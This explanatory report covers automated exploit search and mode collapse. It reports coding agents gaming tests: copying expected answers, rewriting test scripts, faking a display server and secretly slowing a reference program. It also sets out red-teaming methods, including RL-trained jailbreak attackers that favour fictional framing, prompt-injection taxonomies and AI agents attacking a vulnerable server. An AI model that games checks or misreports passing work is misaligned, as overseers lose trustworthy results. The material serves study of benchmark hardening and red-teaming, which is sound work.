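# Coverage and mode collapse in automated exploit search

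## What automated exploit search is and what it can miss

Automated exploit search is the use of AI systems to find flaws in a reward function, an automatic test, a written rule or another AI model. A flaw here is a way to collect the reward, pass the test or follow the letter of the rule without doing what its designers wanted. People have long searched for flaws by hand. Software companies pay testers to break into their products before criminals do, and AI developers run *red-teaming* exercises, in which testers attack a model to learn how it fails. An AI model can make hundreds of thousands of attempts, but it tends to find one or two flaws and then repeat them, leaving the rest undiscovered. Machine-learning researchers call this *mode collapse*. A search's *coverage* is the share of the flaws that it finds.

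### A coding agent that passes without solving

A coding agent is a language model that can open and edit files and run programs. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave several such agents 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, the agent worked in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a set of test cases, and a script that ran the solution on those cases and reported the result. An honest solution was a program that solved the problem for any input. An agent could also cheat by copying the expected answers from the test file into its program, or by rewriting the script so that everything passed. The researchers withheld 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. A program that only looks up answers will usually fail the withheld cases.

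Outright copying was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex copied answers on 0.7 percent of them, Anthropic's Claude Code on 2.1 percent, and Google's Gemini CLI on none. The tests for the other nine problems rejected some correct solutions, and there Codex copied answers on four problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems is a small sample, but the higher rate is plausible because a legitimate program had almost no chance of passing on some of them. In three cases, the hidden tests also failed to catch a shortcut by Claude Code, which passed them and the visible tests only because the test cases were poorly spread.

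Other cheats leave the test files alone. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose tests checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. One agent's program cut the end off its file whenever the file was too long. The test passed, but the file was no longer valid compressed data. Yao and colleagues re-examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4 percent broke some requirement of the task. That figure includes honest oversights as well as cheats, so it is a better measure of how loose the tests were than of how often agents cheat.

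### Target, verifier, exploit and coverage

The *target* is whatever the search probes for flaws, here the test suite. The *verifier* is the program or model that passes or fails each attempt. The *exploiter* is the model or agent that does the searching, whether it is specially trained for the job or has only a prompt and some tools. An *exploit*, or loophole, is an unintended way to pass the verifier or break the rule.

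An agent that passes a task may have solved it, so a pass alone does not show that an exploit exists. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them, and hid the verifiers' code from the models. A model judge classed 75 percent of the 4,848 passing runs as cheating and the rest as real solutions. The cheating runs covered 323 tasks, or 16 percent of all the tasks.

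One of those tasks asked the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The models found three ways around it: installing empty packages under the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, and replacing the program that reports resolutions with one that prints the expected text. These three belong to the task's *failure space*, the set of all exploits that exist in a target, found or not. Nobody can list the full failure space of a real target, and there may be a fourth way to fake the display that none of the three models tried.

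Papers differ on what counts as one exploit, which affects any count of exploits. Zhong and colleagues use the word for a single successful run. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, use it for the mechanism that gets past the verifier, as this report does. Counts of exploitable tasks also differ. The earlier paper lists 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, as exploitable, and the later one lists 47. The two papers share several authors and report the same total of 3,632 cheating runs, so much of the increase probably comes from how they sorted and counted the runs.

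The *success rate* is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an exploit works. These two rates can differ a good deal. When Zeng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the model cheated in 43.5 percent of its attempts and exploited 68.6 percent of the tasks at least once. *Coverage* is the share of the target's distinct exploits that the search has found or, if the full set is unknown, the share it has found of a stated list of exploit types. An exploiter that faked the display a thousand times with empty packages would have a 100 percent success rate on that task but would have found only one of at least three exploits.

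### A toy target with ten loopholes

Nobody can compute the true coverage of a search against a real target, because nobody knows the target's failure space. We can compute it for an invented target. Suppose a verifier has exactly ten loopholes, and one particular exploiter hits them with the following chances.

| Loophole | Chance that one attempt hits it | Average hits in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
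| 1 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 5 |
| None (the attempt fails) | 0.53 | 530 |

The ten chances add up to 0.47, which is this exploiter's success rate. The set-up assumes that an attempt hits at most one loophole, that attempts do not influence one another and that the chances stay fixed. Real searches break all three assumptions to some degree. The chances also depend on both the exploiter and the target, so another exploiter facing the same ten loopholes would have different chances, and might hit loophole 9 in half its attempts.

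An exploiter that hit loophole 1 on every attempt would have a success rate of 100 percent and a coverage of 10 percent. The exploiter in the table fails more often than it succeeds, but given enough attempts it will find all ten loopholes. Even after 100 attempts, the chance that it has never hit loophole 10 is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61 percent. In a real search, nobody would have the table to show that a loophole was missing.

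### What people use the search for

The most direct use of exploit search is repair. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) says the aim of red teaming is to find as many different ways to break a system as possible, so that developers can patch the weak spots before release. But they can only patch what the search finds. If a search of the toy target reports loopholes 1 and 2 and the designers close both, the same exploiter's success rate falls from 47 to 17 percent, even though eight of the ten loopholes are still open. Similarly, in the display task, checking that the resolution program is genuine does nothing about the empty packages.

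A search can also test an objective before a stronger optimizer is applied to it. An optimizer is any process that pushes a score upward, such as training a more capable model on the same tests. Training involves so many attempts that it is likely to find loopholes a short search would miss. The toy exploiter has a 61 percent chance of missing loophole 10 in 100 attempts, but less than a 1 percent chance of missing it in 1,000. A stronger model may also be much more likely to find the loophole on each attempt. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark that scores agents on how much faster their graphics-chip code runs than a reference program. An agent can raise that score by secretly slowing the reference. In 49 attempts on one task, models did this twice when they could see the verifier's code and never when they could not.

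Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, find and close loopholes in Terminal Bench tasks, then had stronger models attack the repaired tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which could see the verifier's code, cheated successfully on 99.3 percent of its attempts before the repairs and still did so on 63.1 percent afterwards.

Developers also use successful attacks as training data, either to teach a model to resist them or to teach a detector to recognise them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues that an attacker that keeps repeating similar attacks gives the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from. A thousand attempts on the toy target would yield about 470 successful examples, of which about 300 would show loophole 1 or 2. Only about ten would show loophole 9 or 10, so a defender trained on this set would see very little of the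 rare loopholes.

### How reinforcement learning trains an exploiter

Some exploiters are ordinary models with a prompt that tells them to look for loopholes. Others learn to find them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate this training with a household robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. If the designers instead reward the robot for reducing visible clutter, it may learn to hide things in the wrong cabinets. Reinforcement learning therefore finds exploits even when nobody asks for them, and an exploiter's trainers make finding them the goal.

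The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do. For a language model, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the model as the policy. The model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software *samples* one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives $\pi_\theta(x)$, the chance that the model writes the whole text $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. So an exploiter with a fixed prompt has many possible attempts, some likely and some very unlikely, and mode collapse is a change in how probability is distributed over those attempts.

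Each attempt then receives a *reward* $R(x)$. In the simplest scheme the reward is 1 if the exploit works and 0 if it does not. Training tries to raise the average reward over everything the policy might write, which is the *expected reward*:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,R(x)$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is simply the success rate per attempt, so the toy exploiter starts with $J = 0.47$. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) breaks the basic training loop into sampling some attempts, scoring each one, and updating the model so that the score goes up. The update follows the gradient of $J$, the direction in which small changes to $\theta$ raise it fastest:

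$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over sampled attempts. For each attempt, training shifts the model toward writing that text again, in proportion to the reward. The formula needs only the value of $R$ for each attempt, not its slope, so any pass-or-fail script can supply the reward, including a test suite that wasn't designed for training.

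Trainers rarely start from nothing. They take a model that already writes fluently and try not to wreck it, which is why they often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the combined objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[R(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

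where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large $\beta$ keeps the exploiter close to its original habits. A small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

### The 2022 experiments and the present scale

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set up the arrangement that much later work follows. A "red" language model wrote questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. They wanted the questions to be diverse from the start, to catch different kinds of failure and maximize test coverage.

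"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" began by prompting a red model for half a million questions without training it further. Of these, 18,444, or about 3.7 percent, drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning with the weakest drift penalty raised the success rate to more than 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions then contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The penalty was meant to keep the red model from collapsing onto a single high-reward question, and the researchers describe weakening it as sacrificing diversity for reward. A somewhat stronger penalty produced questions about as difficult and as varied as those that paid human testers wrote.

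Perez and colleagues did not claim that the method finds every failure. A red model with biases from its training text will try some topics more often than others, so the researchers generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to reach the neglected ones. Generating more questions does not help with failures that the classifier cannot recognise, because these are never recorded, however often the search triggers them.

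In 2024, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues) still described finding attacks that are both diverse and effective as a core challenge, and found that earlier methods usually achieved only one of the two. Training runs have since grown much larger. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an exploiter that OpenAI trained with as much computing power as some of its largest runs for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product. The difficulty remains, as Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) again found that attacks became less diverse under reinforcement learning, and that training the defender alongside the attacker delayed this narrowing but did not prevent it.

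## Why exploiters settle on a few loopholes

Exploiters trained with reinforcement learning settle on a few loopholes for two main reasons. The usual objective does not reward using a variety of loopholes, and each training update favours the ones the exploiter already uses often. The toy target with ten loopholes is simple enough that both effects can be calculated exactly.

### Expected reward ignores breadth

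If each exploit gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, an exploiter that always uses loophole 1 has an expected reward $J$ of 1. So does an exploiter that chooses uniformly at random among all ten loopholes, or any other mixture that never fails. The uniform mixture is much more useful to someone repairing the target, because it reveals all ten loopholes in about 30 attempts on average, while the first policy never reveals more than one. Since the objective scores these policies equally, the one that training produces depends on the starting model and the path that training takes.

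### Common loopholes pull ahead of rare ones

The simplest policy to analyse has one adjustable score $\theta_i$ for each possible outcome, here the ten loopholes and failure. A *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}$$

Raising one score raises the probability of that outcome and lowers all the others, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Differentiating $J$ with respect to one score gives

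$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(R_i - J)$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for outcome $i$. So the score of a loophole rises in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, and also in proportion to how often the exploiter already uses it. The second factor causes the narrowing. For two loopholes $i$ and $j$ that both pay 1, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities (the *log-odds*) changes at the rate

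$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (p_i - p_j)(1 - J)$$

where $t$ measures the amount of training. The right-hand side is positive whenever $i$ is the more common of the two. At the start, loophole 1 has a probability of 0.20, loophole 10 has 0.005 and $J$ is 0.47, so the log-odds grow at a rate of about 0.10. Loophole 1 starts 40 times as likely as loophole 10 and pulls further ahead from there, although both pay exactly the same.

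These equations have an exact solution because, at any point in training, $e^{-\theta_i}$ has fallen by the same amount for every loophole with a reward of 1. The solution gives the following shares for the toy target.

| Success rate | Share of successes from loophole 1 | From loophole 2 | From loopholes 9 and 10 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (start) | 43% | 21% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 17% | 1.2% |
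| 99% | 79% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 4% | 0.2% |

The factor $(1 - J)$ slows the narrowing as failures disappear. In the equations the narrowing never stops, but late in training each tenfold cut in failures takes roughly ten times as long, so a real run would end partway down the table. Someone who saw only the 99 percent success rate might conclude that the search had gone well.

Two loopholes with exactly equal probabilities would stay equal under these equations, but the balance is unstable. Real training uses a limited sample of attempts, so one loophole will turn up slightly more often by chance and become the common one from then on.

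A real language model shares parameters across texts instead of keeping a separate score for each loophole, so rewarding one text also makes similar texts more likely. A rare loophole that resembles a common one may therefore become more likely along with it, while an unrelated one becomes less likely. The softmax equations reliably predict the direction of the drift, but not its speed in a large model.

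### Unequal pay and loopholes that never come up

Loopholes seldom earn the same average reward. Some verifiers give graded scores, and even with a pass-or-fail verifier, an attack that works on 60 percent of attempts earns more on average than one that works on 50 percent. $J$ is then an average of unequal rewards, so it reaches its maximum only when all the probability is on the loophole with the highest average reward. If training ran long enough and sampled every loophole, only that one would remain in use, or several if they tied for the highest.

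Training that stops earlier may favour a different loophole. Suppose loophole 10 gives a reward of 1.0 and the other nine give 0.9. At the start, the log-odds of loophole 10 over loophole 1 change at the rate $0.005 \times (1 - 0.42) - 0.20 \times (0.9 - 0.42)$, or about −0.09, so the best loophole becomes less likely relative to a worse one that is 40 times as common. Loophole 10 starts to gain on loophole 1 only when the average reward is close to 0.9. By then it is even rarer and gains very slowly. A short run would end with the exploiter using loophole 1 almost all the time and missing the better loophole.

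The equations also describe the average update, to which every outcome contributes. In practice, trainers estimate the gradient from the attempts the policy sampled, and a loophole that never appears among them gets no reinforcement. In the solved example, the chance that loophole 10 is absent from 100 attempts rises from 61 percent at the start to 76 percent when the success rate reaches 99 percent, and to 90 percent at 99.9 percent. Each round of training makes the missing loophole harder to find in the next. A loophole that the starting model would try once in a billion attempts is effectively outside the search from the start.

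### What a penalty for leaving the starting model does

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with weight $\beta$, changes the best possible policy. To find that policy, write the objective out as $\sum_x \pi(x) R(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$, require that the probabilities add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero. That leaves

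$$R(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the same constant for every $x$. Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

So the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by a factor that depends only on its reward. If two loopholes have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. In the toy target with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy succeeds about 99.995 percent of the time, and loophole 1 supplies 43 percent of the successes, as it did at the start. The penalty prevents narrowing in that case but doesn't broaden coverage, since loophole 10 stays at about 1 percent of successes.

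Unequal rewards are a harder case. Take two loopholes that are equally likely at the start and pay 1.0 and 0.9. Their ratio at the optimum is $e^{0.1/\beta}$:

- at $\beta = 0.1$, about 2.7 to 1
- at $\beta = 0.02$, about 148 to 1

The difference in pay is 10 percent in both cases. A fivefold cut in the penalty turns a mild preference into near-total dominance.

Trainers often can't keep $\beta$ high against a hard target, because a penalty strong enough to protect breadth can leave the exploiter nearly useless. If the starting model succeeds once in a million attempts, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000, which raises the success rate to only 2 percent. At $\beta = 0.02$ the optimum succeeds almost every time. The harder the target, the more tempting it is to weaken the penalty. When Perez and colleagues did so in the Gopher experiments, one word appeared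 in most of the questions.

The formula describes the optimum, which a training run may not reach. With a small penalty and large updates, the exploiter can follow the path in the table above and lose its rare loopholes early, even if the optimum would have kept them. The penalty then does little to help the exploiter find them again, because it is also estimated from the texts the exploiter still writes.

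### Attackers that narrowed under training

Two preprints by the same researcher followed this process in a language model trained to attack another. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. For each harmful request on a list, the attacker wrote 16 different prompts meant to make the defender comply. A classifier marked each prompt a success or a failure, with no reward for novelty. The attacker then trained with GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against the others in its group of 16. A lone success in a group gets a weight of nearly 4, while each success gets a weight of about 1 when half the group succeeds. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the group adds nothing to the training.

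*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports three runs in which the defender also trained, learning to refuse the attacks that had worked. The experiment measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same request, using an encoder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. After 24 attacker updates, this distance had fallen to 63, 61 and 63 percent of its starting value in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first prompt succeeded rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 81 percent.

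The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed during training. Before training, none of the successes presented the request as fiction or a thought experiment. In the last three rounds of attacks, 63 percent did. Requests to put the content in another form, such as a translation or a summary, fell from 65 percent of successes to 16 percent, and disguised wording fell from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. The untrained attacker had only 20 successes, so its percentages are rough. The final mix of attacks also differed among the three runs. Fictional framing accounted for 79 percent of successes at the end of one run and 32 percent in another, where successes were spread fairly evenly among four kinds of attack.

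Part of the drop in variety may come from how it was measured. The attacks grew longer during training, and the encoder tends to place long texts closer together. In a comparison of attacks matched for length, the runs kept 68 to 72 percent of their starting variety. The decision to end training also came after some results were known, which can make the final figures look better than they should. The shift in the kinds of attack is harder to explain by length, because fictional framing gained a similar share among short, medium and long attacks.

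That experiment could not show what caused the narrowing because it had no comparison run. Tava then ran three versions for 24 iterations each, changing one thing at a time. In the first, the attacker and defender trained together as before. In the second, the defender was frozen. In the third, both trained, but the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was halved.

| | Trained together | Frozen defender | Half-size updates |
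|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept at iteration 12 | 89% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Variety kept at iteration 24 | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Mean distance between attacks on one request at iteration 24 (0.211 before training) | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.151 |
| Attacks with the commonest opening, iterations 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Test attacks that succeeded at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The opening in the fourth row is an attack's first four words. By the end, in two of the three versions, the attacker began more than four in five attacks with the same four words, whatever the request was about. Other openings still worked. Late in the first version, they succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the common opening. In the frozen version, the figures were 47 and 60 percent. The common opening dominated with an advantage of only 10 to 13 points, much as a small difference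 in reward can lead to dominance in the formula for the optimum.

Several other measurements fit the derivation. At every one of 72 updates in the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, so each update trained the attacker toward a narrower set than it had just written. Attacks that closely resembled a success from the previous iteration also worked more often, by 13 to 14 percentage points in the first half of training. In the first version, the training weights initially favoured the common opening. Once that opening dominated, its average weight fell to around zero and the alternatives took negative weights. Group-relative scoring would produce this pattern, since an attack that fills most of the group sets the average that the others must beat.

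Tava also tested simpler explanations. Training used only about a third of the available attacks each time, chosen at random, but these were as varied as the rest. A few very large early updates might have pushed the attacker toward a narrow set of attacks, but the version with half-size updates had no such jumps and still lost 29 percent of its variety. Halving the learning rate mostly delayed the loss, and this version looked better than it was because it had learned less. Among checkpoints with similar success rates, it was less varied than the version with full-size updates, although each comparison rested on only one to four checkpoints.

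Training the defender also delayed the narrowing by about six iterations. Some delay is expected, because a defender that learns to refuse the most common attack lowers that attack's reward. But each defender update was small, and attacks resembling earlier successes had the same advantage right after an update as between updates. A stronger defender might have changed the result.

Each version had only one run, and luck played a part, since the first two versions already differed noticeably in variety before the first defender update, when their settings were still identical. The gap at iteration 12 is still hard to attribute to chance alone, because four runs with a trained defender had kept between 70 and 89 percent by then, against 50 percent with the frozen one. Tava did not measure whether the training weights directly raised the probability of particular attacks, and did not try a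 reward for variety. One classifier judged every attack, so the favoured opening may partly reflect a quirk of that classifier. The evidence fits the derivation well but doesn't prove that the same mechanism was at work.

### An attacker that broadened

An attacker's strategies have also broadened during co-training. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests while a defender learned to refuse them, with the two taking turns every 15 steps. A larger model sorted the attacker's rewrites into 20 categories at intervals over 300 steps of training. One attacker had first been trained on thousands of example rewrites in many styles, such as role play, appeals to authority and slang. During reinforcement learning, its mix of strategies broadened to include kinds that were rare or absent in the examples, such as requests buried under many conditions.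 Some of the styles that had dominated the examples became less common.

A second attacker in the same experiment narrowed its range of strategies. It began as an ordinary instruction-tuned model, without initial training on examples, and came to concentrate on a few strategies, especially invented scenarios that call for a decision. Both attackers faced defenders that were learning at the same time, so a changing defender alone cannot explain why the first attacker broadened. The obvious difference is that the first attacker was initially trained on examples. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce strategies that the policy samples, and the examples made many strategies likely enough to sample. The model without that training also refused many of the rewrites, which left few samples to reinforce. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on this initial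 training.

A varied start alone probably would not widen the mix further, since under the softmax equations the mix narrows even when it starts with ten live loopholes. Something must also reduce the reward for common strategies. The defender in *MAGIC* took as many training steps as the attacker, so it may have learned to block common strategies faster than Tava's defender did. The *MAGIC* attacker also trained on 15,000 harmful requests, compared with 96 for each of Tava's attackers, and a wider range of requests may leave room for more varied methods. The *MAGIC* attacker had no drift penalty, so a penalty can't explain its variety.

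The two groups also measured different things. Wen and colleagues counted categories of strategy and showed the results in a chart, while Tava measured distance between texts. These measures can move in opposite directions. In one of Tava's runs, the successes spread more evenly over the strategy categories during training, while the average distance between attacks in the same category fell from 0.208 to 0.130. *MAGIC* gives no distances that would show whether its attacks also became more alike within categories. The cleanest test would be to run Tava's setup from a starting model trained on varied examples and record both measures.

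None of this shows how broad the *MAGIC* attacker's strategies were in absolute terms. Its rewrites got past the model it had started from 58 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the untrained attacker's rewrites, so training had made it more effective. Against a defender trained in the same process, it succeeded only 9 percent of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker. By then the defender had caught up with the attacker's strategies.

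### Agents that only follow a prompt

An exploiter can settle on a few loopholes even without further reinforcement learning. The underlying model's developers have usually already applied reinforcement learning to it, which earlier work cited by Tava found to reduce the variety of a model's output. Each new run also samples from the same fixed distribution, with no memory of what previous runs tried.

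Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how much such runs differ. Four models each tried 100 times to break into the same server, which Erdem had built with three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop with a flaw in its database queries, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server open to anonymous visitors. A control program passed each model's commands to the server and returned the results, for up to 25 turns. Each turn carried a label for the stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance or work on the web shop, and Erdem counted the different sequences of stages each model produced.

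| Model | Distinct sequences in 100 runs | Runs that broke all three services | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 61 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | 85 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69 | 25 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 56 | 0.3 |

These counts are not a ranking of the models. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and Erdem's program left Claude's at its default, which should have made its runs more varied than the other models'. But overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and most of these produced the same short sequence. The two errors have opposite effects on variety, and Erdem excludes Claude from the comparison. Claude's successful runs still followed a small set of very similar routes.

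Some of the similarity between runs also comes from the control program, whose instructions listed the stages in order and told a model to move on if it repeated itself or stayed on one service for three turns. Longer runs also have more chances to differ, and GPT-4o-mini used about 24 turns on average, compared with 16 for Gemini. All 56 of GPT-4o-mini's fully successful runs had different sequences, so its variety did not come from the runs that hit the turn limit. But those 56 runs broke the same three services. Gemini broke all three more often with half as many sequences, because a different order of stages need not mean a different exploit.

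Other repeated behaviors affected coverage more. In 52 of its runs, Qwen declared the job complete before it had broken all three services, usually after one or two. Qwen started with the file server in 63 percent of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 82 percent, while Claude and Gemini started with the web shop. After finding a password on the file server, Qwen tried it on the remote login in 57 percent of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49 percent. Claude and Gemini never did so in 100 runs each. With no cases in 100 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate extends up to 3.7 percent, so many more runs of either model might have produced very few cases, or none.

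Memory may explain part of that gap. Qwen could see the whole conversation, while the other three models could see only the opening messages and about the last five exchanges, and GPT-4o-mini took more turns than any of the others. Erdem's design can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its memory. All four are older models, and a stronger agent might vary its approach more. Still, each model has its own habits, which appear as early as the first service it attacks.

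## Counting distinct exploits and noticing collapse

In Erdem's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's fully successful runs include 56 ways into the server if we count sequences of stages, but only three if we count broken services. Any coverage figure depends on how we decide whether two exploits are the same.

### When two exploits count as one

The simplest rule treats every different text as a different exploit. It needs no judgement, but it overcounts badly, since an exploit with one renamed variable counts as new. The best measurements of this overcounting come from software security. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash, and its users have to decide which crashes come from the same bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes 24-hour runs of two fuzzers against cxxfilt, a small programming utility. The fuzzers counted a crash as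 new whenever the program had taken a different enough route through its code. By that rule they found 57,044 unique crashes, which came from nine bugs.

A looser rule uses an encoder and counts two exploits as the same if their vectors are closer together than some threshold. This catches simple rewording, but the threshold is arbitrary and the vectors reflect an exploit's subject as well as its method. This second problem affects *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PIPETTE* that details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate the similarity between whole injections, so two attacks can use the same trick while sharing almost no words. Beutel and colleagues measured variety of style separately from variety of attacks. Because variety was hard to measure, they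 also printed sample attacks for readers to compare.

A taxonomy is a list of types written down before counting. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses one that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker builds the planted text, with 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A shared list lets researchers compare searches and calculate coverage as a percentage of the listed types, but it misses any type that nobody thought of. One exploit can also belong to several types, so an attacker can raise its coverage by putting many techniques into every text. On a small benchmark of 41 scenarios, injections from an attacker called PIMiner combined about five techniques each, while AutoPI's combined fewer than two. In samples of equal size, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average and AutoPI covered 8.8, but these counts don't show which of the roughly five techniques in a PIMiner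 injection made it succeed.

Designers usually want to know about root causes. Two exploits share a root cause if the same flaw in the target lets both through. Someone has to diagnose each exploit to establish that, and shortcuts can count one flaw several times or several flaws as one. Many fuzzers group crashes by *stack hash*, a fingerprint of the chain of functions running at the moment of the crash. *FirmReBugger* (2026) gives an example in which one bug in a device's built-in software produces two different call chains, and warns that such shortcuts can also merge separate bugs. In the cxxfilt runs, nine bugs produced 595 fingerprints. About 16 percent of the fingerprints matched more than one bug, and one bug had no fingerprint of its own, so a tool that kept one crash per fingerprint could have discarded every crash from that bug.

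The same-repair rule replaces diagnosis with a test, counting two exploits as one if a single patch stops both. The cxxfilt researchers applied it by building 812 successive versions of the program, running every crashing input on each version and noting which change stopped each crash. *FuzzerAid* (2022) uses the same rule. Both require the patch to be minimal, because a patch that disabled the whole program would stop every crash and merge every bug into one. The cxxfilt researchers had to split one bundle of changes into five separate fixes before counting.

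This rule works well for tests, reward functions and written rules, because their designers can patch one thing, replay the stored exploits and see which still work. It works poorly for AI models, because the usual repair is more training, which changes a model's response to many attacks at once and isn't minimal in any clear sense. Some exploits also depend on two flaws together, so patching either one stops them and they belong to both groups.

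### Six exploits counted five ways

Suppose a task asks an agent to write a sorting program. A test folder holds the test script, a file of expected answers and a results file where the script records a pass. The script calls a comparison tool installed elsewhere on the machine. An exploiter finds six ways to pass.

| Exploit | What it does |
|---|---|
| A | The program reads the expected answers from the answer file as it runs |
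| B | The same program as A, with its variables renamed |
| C | The program contains its own copy of the expected answers |
| D | The agent replaces the test script with one that always reports a pass |
| E | The agent edits the results file so that it records a pass |
| F | The agent replaces the comparison tool with one that always reports a match |

| Rule | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
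| Embedding distance | AB, C, DE, F | 4 |
| Taxonomy (copies answers, tampers with the check) | ABC, DEF | 2 |
| Root cause | ABC, D, E, F | 4 |
| Same repair | ABC, DE, F | 3 |

The embedding row assumes that the encoder groups the two near-identical programs together and the two short file edits together. In the root-cause row, the four flaws are readable answers, a script the agent can change, a results file it can change and a comparison tool it can swap. Three repairs cover all four flaws. Hiding the answers stops A, B and C, changing permissions once on the test folder stops D and E, and using a clean copy of the tool stops F. A stricter reader might count the permission change as two repairs, since it protects two files, for a total of four.

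The embedding rule and the root-cause rule both give a count of four distinct exploits, but they group the exploits differently, so two searches with matching counts may have found different exploits.

The purpose of the search should determine the counting rule. A designer who will patch the target needs to know how many repairs to make. Someone collecting attacks to train a defender needs to know how many methods the search found, since a defender trained on A would learn almost nothing from B. A published taxonomy is best for comparing searches. Researchers have to choose the rule before the run, because choosing it afterwards would let them report the same six exploits as either two finds or six.

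### Measures of variety and their formulas

Suppose a search has produced $N$ successful exploits, and the chosen rule sorts them into types. Let $n_k$ be the number of successes of type $k$, and $p_k = n_k/N$ their share. The *number of distinct exploits*, $S$, is the number of types with at least one success. If the types come from a list of $K$, *taxonomy coverage* is

$$C = \frac{S}{K}$$

Neither figure changes if one type supplies almost all the successes. *Entropy* takes the shares into account:

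$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

It is zero when every success has the same type and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ types are equally common. Dividing by that maximum gives the *normalised entropy*, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

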